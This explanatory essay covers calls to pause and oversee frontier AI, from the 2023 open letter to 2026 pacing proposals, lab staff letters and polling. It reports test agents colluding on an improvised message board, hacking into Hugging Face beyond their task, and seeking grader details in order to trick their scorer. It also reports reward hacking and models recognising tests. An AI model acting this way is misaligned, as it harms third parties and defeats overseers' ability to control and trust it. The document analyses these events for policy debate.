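# Public calls to stop, disclose and oversee advanced AI, and what meeting them involves

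## What people are asking for, and what set off the calls

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, campaigners, scientists, legislators and, more recently, the companies' own staff have called for limits on this work. Some want developers to stop part of it, some want them to disclose what they are building and what goes wrong, and some want a guarantee that humans will stay in charge of the resulting systems. Many people make all three demands, and the slogans mix them, but each demand needs its own rule and its own way to check whether anyone has met it.

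### Stop, disclose, keep humans in charge

Calls to stop differ in how far they go. A pause is a halt that ends on a date or when a stated condition is met, while a ban has no planned end. Pacing limits how fast capabilities advance without halting training. A shutdown takes an existing system out of operation. Any of these would require developers to give up something, usually a training run. Governments would have to make the restraint compulsory, because a company that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals. They would then have to reach agreement with other governments, because a country that holds back alone faces the same problem.

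Disclosure means that developers report what they train, what their tests found and what went wrong, and let outsiders check. According to The Decoder, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wants companies to log every incident of agent misbehaviour and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. Governments' role is to require such reports and employ people who can understand them.

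Human oversight means that people can understand, correct and stop an AI system while it is in use. Developers would have to build in the means to do this, and governments would have to require it. Some people who call for oversight mean more broadly that elected bodies should decide how fast AI advances. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI took that view in a comment that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Wolfe added that democratic decisions are impossible if the public lacks the information to make them, and that transparency alone will not solve an international race. That seems right, and it explains why people tend to make these demands together. Without disclosure, nobody can verify a halt or know whether a system is under control, but disclosure alone does not slow AI development.

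### How developers make and test a frontier model

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts automatically. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as a list of rules. Training begins with pretraining, which Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* defines as feeding the model enormous datasets to raise its raw capability. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well.

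Developers test a model during and after training, often in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that should keep its actions from affecting the outside world. A model is deployed when customers or the developer's own staff put it to use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the protections on the company's released models: standing instructions, automatic review of the model's actions, and classifiers that flag dangerous activity.

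An agent is an AI system that uses software tools over many steps, with little or no human input between them. It might search for a file, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Agents operate during training and testing as well as after release, so they can do damage before the public has heard of the model behind them.

### Why nobody can yet guarantee alignment

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. Training rewards a high score from a grader, and a system can learn to score well without doing what was intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. In an old example that OpenAI reproduces, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. OpenAI found that during one training run in 2026 its agents increasingly searched for hidden files and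 for the code that would grade them, and that the training then reinforced this behavior. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

Testing cannot close the gap. It can prove that a model is able to misbehave, but a clean result shows only that the model behaved on those tasks and under those conditions, and an agent may meet far more situations after release than any test set covers. Conditions also matter a great deal. When OpenAI reran one hacking evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This is good news about the product,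 but it also means that results from one setting may be a poor guide to another, even when the weights are identical.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If a model behaves differently once it has identified an evaluation, a pass is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Coxon is only one insider, but OpenAI has published reasoning in which its agents discussed at length how a grader worked, though in that case the recognition led to more elaborate cheating rather than a show of good behaviour. Xerxes, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind whose comment thezvi also reproduced, said, "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

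### Who has to prove what

A company may ordinarily build and release software until somebody shows that it causes harm. If no test can show that a frontier model is safe, or show in advance that it will do something terrible, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. The calls to stop would put that burden on the developer.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for powerful systems to be developed only once there is justified confidence that their effects will be positive and their risks manageable. It also called for safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The phrase comes from criminal trials, where the accuser has to meet that standard, but here the burden would fall on the developer.

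Safety beyond reasonable doubt is a very demanding standard, and the letter is not consistent about it. Its footnote to the phrase cites as precedent the OECD's principle that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk", but a regulator could find that a system met the OECD test and still have many reasonable doubts. If testing alone cannot establish safety beyond reasonable doubt, a pause until someone does so is close to a ban, at least until researchers find some other kind of evidence, such as a reliable way to read a model's aims from its weights. A pause until the risk is no longer unreasonable could end much sooner, but someone has to decide what is reasonable.

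### The public statements of 2023 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published the open letter in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories, who now number 31,810, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to one quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signatories said they did not want to pause AI development in general. They also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm. The letter contained all the demands that campaigners are still making.

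The letter was unenforceable as written because it gave no measure of "more powerful than GPT-4", such as computing power or test scores, and named nobody to verify compliance.

No such pause followed. In the same week, European researchers called for tighter regulation and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, demanded a complete shutdown, but The Conversation found no sign of the industry slowing. A senior Microsoft executive had reportedly said that month that pressure from the chief executive to get GPT-4 and other new models to the public was "very, very high". By July 2026 OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. That model was several generations beyond the limit proposed in 2023.

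Two months after the letter, the heads of some AI laboratories were willing to sign a one-sentence statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the text, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists. The statement committed them to nothing, but later campaigners could use it to show that the fear of extinction was not held only by outsiders.

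In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued a new call, the Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and "strong public buy-in". The statement has no deadline and no reference model. The accompanying text, which thezvi quoted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety reported on it, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. The count has since reached 134,015.

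The superintelligence statement proposes a pause of unknown length, though people often call it a ban, because it sets conditions for lifting the prohibition. It doesn't cover today's models, which probably helped widen support but creates a difficulty the 2023 letter did not have. That letter could refer to GPT-4, an existing model. Because superintelligence doesn't exist, a regulator would have to decide before a training run whether the result might qualify. The statement also names no body to judge when scientists agree or when the public has consented.

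### The Hugging Face break-in

Until the summer of 2026, the case for stopping rested mostly on argument and laboratory examples. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

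OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a test program by one specified route and bring back a piece of data as proof. The agents should have had no contact with one another and no access to the internet. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible; ExploitGym's creators put the share at roughly 30 to 40 per cent. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these asked for help in a shared internal system that other agents could read. Within hours more than 50 had joined in. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to send over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 per cent ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the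 market.

In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described agents going to extreme lengths to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues revised that account. Most of the agents involved could already produce the required data by cheating, but their reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got it and fail them. They were mainly looking for information about the scorer so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the effort could not have raised any scores.

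The agents' written reasoning also shows that many of them judged that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent took part. OpenAI published some exceptions, including one agent that called the activity on the board clearly unethical and left.

OpenAI did not stop the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended together early on 12 July, including those of all the agents that investigators had identified as coordinators. The investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion itself, cut off the remaining access on 13 July and disclosed the incident on 16 July, without yet knowing whose agents they were. Meanwhile, agents kept moving through OpenAI's own research network. A security alert there on 19 July led staff to begin halting the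 test runs. They connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed the connection publicly the next day. There had been earlier signs. One OpenAI team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and the agents' traffic had knocked out the shared system on 4 July. Security staff rebuilt the system and testing resumed, because the people in charge of the response did not know what that team had seen in May.

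OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. It also reported that its monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. OpenAI made this claim in hindsight and has since improved the monitoring system, but the claim is plausible because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing. California later sued the company over the attack.

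The investigation had limits that affect how far its findings can be relied on. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the seven questions, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had six days on its premises and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they cannot rule out that the agents misled them. Their remit did not cover whether the company's safeguards or planned remedies were adequate.

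No human directed the attack, though OpenAI had told the agents to hack, had left off the protections it uses in its products, and had set them problems with no solution. Nothing in the published reasoning suggests a wish to harm people. The model mainly responsible was never going on sale, so a rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not have covered it.

About a week later, Anthropic announced that its own models had also got out of test environments and into real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*).

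### The companies' staff speak up

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing alone, and that the means to slow together do not exist. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has written essays on pacing, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By one rough count, which used LinkedIn figures for company size, the signatories made up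 nearly 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, about 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The letter therefore shows strong support near the top of these companies but is much weaker evidence of what the rest of their employees think.

Coxon was blunter when he resigned in September. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a thread on X, he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He was referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing part of the work of building their successors. He said that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood it but raced anyway because they believed any rival would be less careful. He wanted a coordinated slowdown and thought that preventing a global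 race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", as The Rundown AI quoted him. He also urged other researchers to call for different conditions.

The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observed that researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. This time, unusually, people still employed at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, added that more senior employees were more concerned. Hubinger also said that today's models are low risk and that the danger lies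 in self-improvement, but many retellings left this out.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported the objection that such talk inflates the companies' valuations and invites regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection doesn't fit Coxon well, since he gave up his equity in order to leave, and admitting that the company has no plan is an odd way to promote it. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement that no one has a method for checking. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate is therefore not eccentric within the field, though it could still be wrong.

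Pachocki had written days earlier that he favoured both voluntary slowing and binding rules. Yet OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, two days after announcing that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Both statements can be true, because a company can halt one stage or run of training while others continue. If a demand for a "pause" does not specify which training it covers, a company could claim to comply by halting only one stage or run.

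### Nearer fears in the same coalition

Many of the people now calling for limits are worried about more immediate harms than extinction. Some are worried about layoffs that companies attribute to AI, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare* covered alongside an open letter on "pro-human" values. Others object to data centres, and protested against them across the United States in July 2026, the same month as the break-in and the staff letter, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Parents are also calling for limits because they worry about what chatbots do to children.

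Data-centre campaigners have already won a halt in New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order for a one-year moratorium on building new data centres above 50 megawatts, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. Unlike the 2023 letter, the order has a government behind it, but it limits construction in only one state and leaves developers free to train models elsewhere.

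These allies agree on slowing down but would disagree about when to start again. Proof that a model is perfectly aligned would resolve Hubinger's worry but would not help someone who loses a job to the model or whose town supplies its electricity. Scientific consensus on safety, one of the conditions in the 2025 statement, addresses only the fear of losing control. People with other concerns get a say through the requirement of public buy-in.

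## Choosing between stopping, slowing and carrying on

Anyone turning these calls into a rule must first decide how much development it should prevent. The broad options are a permanent ban on superintelligence, a conditional pause, slowing development, or carrying on while strengthening the institutions that deal with the consequences.

### The best case for each option

A permanent ban appeals most to people who doubt that anyone will ever be able to show that a superintelligence is safe. A pause with an exit condition gives every company a reason to announce that it has met the condition. If one wrong announcement could kill everybody, it may be better to have no exit. A ban also addresses the worry that an obedient superintelligence would give enormous power to whoever commanded it, which better alignment would not prevent. Few people explicitly ask for a permanent ban, and even the 2025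 statement on superintelligence has exit conditions. The mathematician Häggström (2026) comes close in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop the car, and he lists abandoning the project altogether among Anthropic's options. Under a permanent ban, society gives up whatever superintelligence could have done for it, and governments have to enforce the rule indefinitely while chips and training methods keep improving.

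A conditional pause would keep those benefits possible, but its supporters disagree about who should pause first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by a determined attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed set on racing regardless. Others want individual companies to stop now, whatever their rivals do, a position known as SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to.

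Supporters of pacing want time for safety work without losing the models that safety researchers study, the income that pays for the research, or the American lead over China. Amodei is the best-known advocate, and most of the argument since September has been about his version.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make the best case for carrying on. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. They would therefore concentrate on reforming institutions and making society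 more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence. Their argument is persuasive about jobs or medicine, where somebody has to adopt a system before it changes anything, but less so about an event like the Hugging Face break-in, because the model that did most of the damage was still in testing and had no customers.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September, days after Coxon resigned. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so extra time would be more useful now. Amodei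 believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

This is a good argument about laboratory research, but the 2023 letter had proposed another answer to his question, which was to write shared safety protocols and have outsiders audit them. Three years later, staff at the leading companies were asking the government to help develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown because nobody had built them, even though governments did not need a more capable model to start that work.

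Two developments changed Amodei's mind. He wrote that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, and that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The Hugging Face incident also alarmed him. An equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could have caused a catastrophe, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gave no calculation to support that timeline.

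His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access so that they could confirm the companies were keeping their promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though he expects some of this to be legally difficult without government support. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

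Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. This definition is vague, since "adequate" could mean a week or a year. The only binding step in September was access for evaluators, which does not slow anything by itself.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The urgency of Amodei's case depends on whether AI is accelerating AI research. He wrote that this is starting to happen across the industry. *When AI builds itself*, published by his own company, Anthropic, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. It also says that a system able to design and develop its own successor does not exist yet and is not inevitable.

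A company can write much more code without making better models much faster. METR looked at the speed of development itself. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the finding slightly differently, reporting that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Either speed-up is far smaller than the eightfold rise in code.

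These figures are evidence of a partial speed-up at Anthropic, but they do not show how fast the rest of the industry is moving. The speed-up at Anthropic is enough reason to prepare a limit on self-improvement now, because a limit would be useless once the process was out of control.

### From the essay to draft rules

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation covering frontier companies:

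- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks each time they begin to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run, under a defined administrative process.
- Evaluators from outside would have roughly employee-like access to each company.
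- A company would have to wait, for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could make the wait substantially longer.
- Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

In *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Parekh (2026) says he believes this is the first time the head of a frontier company has asked for a legal speed limit on self-improvement. In the second part of his commentary, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), he adds that the blocking power and the thresholds together come close to a licence to train, which most coverage missed.

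In September Amodei also suggested a cap on the computing power companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Lifland prefers the cap. Officials can count computing power, but nobody has a dependable way to measure whether a model's safety has kept up with its abilities. Given the state of risk assessment, Lifland expects that contested judgement calls about blocking models will be unavoidable. He would still give the government the power to make them, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves. On present evidence he is right about the cap, at least as a first measure.

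Amodei still thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He gives no test for that change of belief, so nobody outside the company could tell when the promise applied. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the good outcome more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, whereas Amodei writes as though good choices at home could achieve most of that reduction.

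### What Anthropic did voluntarily, and how much time it buys

Anthropic also began applying some of this to itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security staff may use it. It postponed pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. It moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security work and is moving over 100 more. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

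The 14 days are less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei recommends for everyone. Häggström worked out what they might achieve on generous assumptions. If six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of no return, and if nothing at all advances during each wait, then humanity gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. Lifland's group used a model of AI progress in which other research continues during the wait, and got less:

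| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and the longer wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Postponing the pretraining run gains much less time. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial", but in Lifland's model it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The company would make up well over nine-tenths of the lost time because its researchers would keep developing better methods while the run waits. Although the model is uncertain,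 it suggests that a rule delaying one stage achieves little if the work that feeds that stage continues.

### Who agreed, and who should set the pace

Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, which also develops frontier models, backed the September essay on the day it appeared. According to Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, warned against losing control of powerful systems or leaving them in a few hands, and said that pacing does not mean stopping innovation. Parekh lists the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft among those who agreed within hours, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia among those who did not. So many leaders probably agreed so quickly partly because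 "pacing" committed them to little at the time.

On the same day as Amodei's sequel, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. Parekh notes that they specify no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, because a limit that rises only with proven safeguards would still be real if somebody independent judged the proof. Altman and Brockman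 have not said who would judge it.

Dave Karpf has a more basic objection. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but argues that every one of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, which is winning the race, and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. Bank supervisors, Amodei's model for embedded evaluators, have influence because their presence is required by law and backed by heavy fines. Karpf also observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public, and the company sold them in November.

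Amodei answers part of this in his sequel. He now wants an agency that could stop Anthropic's own training runs, and federal law that sets a minimum states may exceed. Until such a law exists, Anthropic alone decides whether it waits 14 days or not at all. Investors have not treated its restraint as a sacrifice. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares jumped on the news. Karpf objects to voluntary pacing under a market leader, and someone could fully accept that objection and still want a government to slow the whole industry.

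### The proposal to wait until 2040

In July 2026, two months before Amodei's first essay, Lifland and five co-authors proposed a much longer slowdown in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The scenario describes in detail how events might go if governments took their advice, which they call Plan A. In it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030, according to the announcement by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026).

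Under the deal, companies publish all their AI research, so that each country can see what the others are doing and enforce limits. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios' *First look* that this means "everything but the model weights". Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier and then advance together slowly. The countries also deliberately enter what the proposal calls mutually assured compute destruction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

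Plan A gives two reasons for so long a delay. The first is that if the race continues, humans will probably lose effective control as AI systems become superintelligent. The second is that success would also be dangerous. If one company aligned its systems and reached superintelligence first, a tiny group, or one person, would control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. Publishing the research and letting others catch up would remove the temptation to use that power. Plan A therefore deliberately gives away the lead that Amodei wants to protect.

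Writing the plan as a story forced the authors to say what happens next at each point, and they argue that most AI policy proposals become incoherent when written this way. A coherent story does not make the deal likely. Published research would help any country that stayed outside the deal or cheated on it, so the deal depends on verification between states. The authors know that its political prospects look poor. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably won't listen.

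### If one side stops and its rivals do not

The most common objection to a pause is that rivals would catch up. Parekh reports that Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. If the lead is six months, and every American developer stops for six months while Chinese developers continue at their usual pace, the Chinese developers will have caught up by the time the Americans resume.

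The general sum is simple. The lead that remains is the original lead minus the length of the pause multiplied by the rival's speed, where a speed of 1 is the rival's pace before the pause. For a six-month pause it gives:

| Lead at the start | Rival keeps its full pace | Rival falls to half pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months behind | level |
| 6 months | level | 3 months ahead |
| 12 months | 6 months ahead | 9 months ahead |

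Both the lead and the speed are uncertain. Amodei's figure is closer to a maximum than an average, so the lead at any given moment may be shorter than six months. In that case, even a six-month pause would put the Americans behind.

A developer that is behind can advance faster by studying the leader's products and published methods, but it loses that help once it catches up. It then needs new ideas and enough computing power to test them. Amodei wants tighter American export controls on China, which could make that computing power harder to get. A shortage would be a reason to expect a Chinese developer to slow down after catching up, but it would not show that the developer would fail to catch up.

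A company that stops alone could soon be overtaken by another American developer, because they are rarely more than a few months apart. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes, second-hand, a statement by Anthropic that a pause by one company would change which company leads but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing.

The calculation also assumes that the rival would ignore the pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a unilateral pause that would test this assumption. A frontier company announces that it has stopped capability research, defined in a way that suits its own teams, and moves the staff to alignment and products. If others do not follow, it resumes training, having lost at most the time the trial took. Irving concedes that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether rivals were responding, and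 that companies seldom act on such evidence.

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the short leads. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues that companies can take demanding precautions only while they are ahead, so a pause by the leaders would push everyone towards riskier strategies. The writer Scott Alexander, quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), would prefer a mutual pause that includes governments or, failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, he wants to keep open a plan in which the careful companies build powerful AI as early as they can, then use their lead to make it safe before a careless rival arrives. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this plan is the same as openly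 racing for dominance, since in both cases people who think they are the good guys speed up.

Short leads are also a problem for that fallback. A three-month lead allows at most three months of safety work, whereas Amodei hopes for a year or two and Lifland wants many years. If leads are too short for a lone pause to be safe, they are also too short for the winner to do the work that was supposed to justify racing. Both problems point towards a slowdown that includes the main rivals.

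### Delayed benefits, stored-up compute and concentrated power

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so a ten-year delay could also lead to a great many deaths. His own father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Supporters of a pause can reply that a halt to frontier training leaves today's models in use, including in medicine, and that Irving's version would move more staff onto products. This reply holds for a pause of months but only partly for a delay until 2040, because the largest benefits may need more capable systems. Whether the delay is justified depends on how much each year of safety research reduces the danger, which Amodei and Lifland disagree about.

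A pause could also end with a sudden jump in AI capabilities. If developers stop training but keep buying chips and improving their methods, the first run after the pause will be much larger and better than the last one before it, and safety staff will face several steps of progress at once. Researchers call this an overhang. The modelled result for Anthropic's postponed run, in which continued research makes up almost all the delay, is a small example. The remedy is for the rule to cap research computing during the pause and limit the size of each step afterwards. Plan A does something like this by having companies scale up slowly together. These limits make the rule more intrusive, since inspectors have to watch research as well as large training runs.

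A government that exempted its own military or security projects from a pause would leave the most capable systems with the people who already have the most power. Even a pause without formal exemptions favours whoever has the best model when it begins. Anthropic's halt to general releases has a mild version of this effect, because the public waits for new models that the company's own staff may use. Altman and Brockman argue that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power, but the AI Futures Project expects the race to end with one small group in command. A pause that stopped internal use as well as release, applied to state projects, and opened the research to outsiders would answer much of the objection that pausing concentrates power. Governments would most resist including their own projects, but if those were exempt, rival countries would have little reason to believe that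 the pause was real.

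## Measuring public support and pressing the demand

A slowdown that covers all the main rivals would need government support, and elected governments take notice of what voters want. Polls measure people's preferences fairly well, but they measure much less well what people would give up to get what they prefer, or whether the issue would change their vote.

### How to read a poll on AI

The first thing to check is how the pollster found its respondents. In a probability survey, the pollster picks people at random, for example by dialling random telephone numbers, whereas in an opt-in survey people sign themselves up. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives an example of how far the results can differ. An opt-in poll found that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew Research Center put the same question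 to a randomly recruited panel, it got 3 per cent.

Roser therefore compared only probability surveys, using five of American adults from 2026. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap depended on the answers offered. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37 per cent chose, while 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac University asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55 per cent chose harm and 34 per cent good. A campaigner can therefore truthfully put the share of Americans who are positive about AI at 9 per cent, while an industry lobbyist can put it at 34 per cent.

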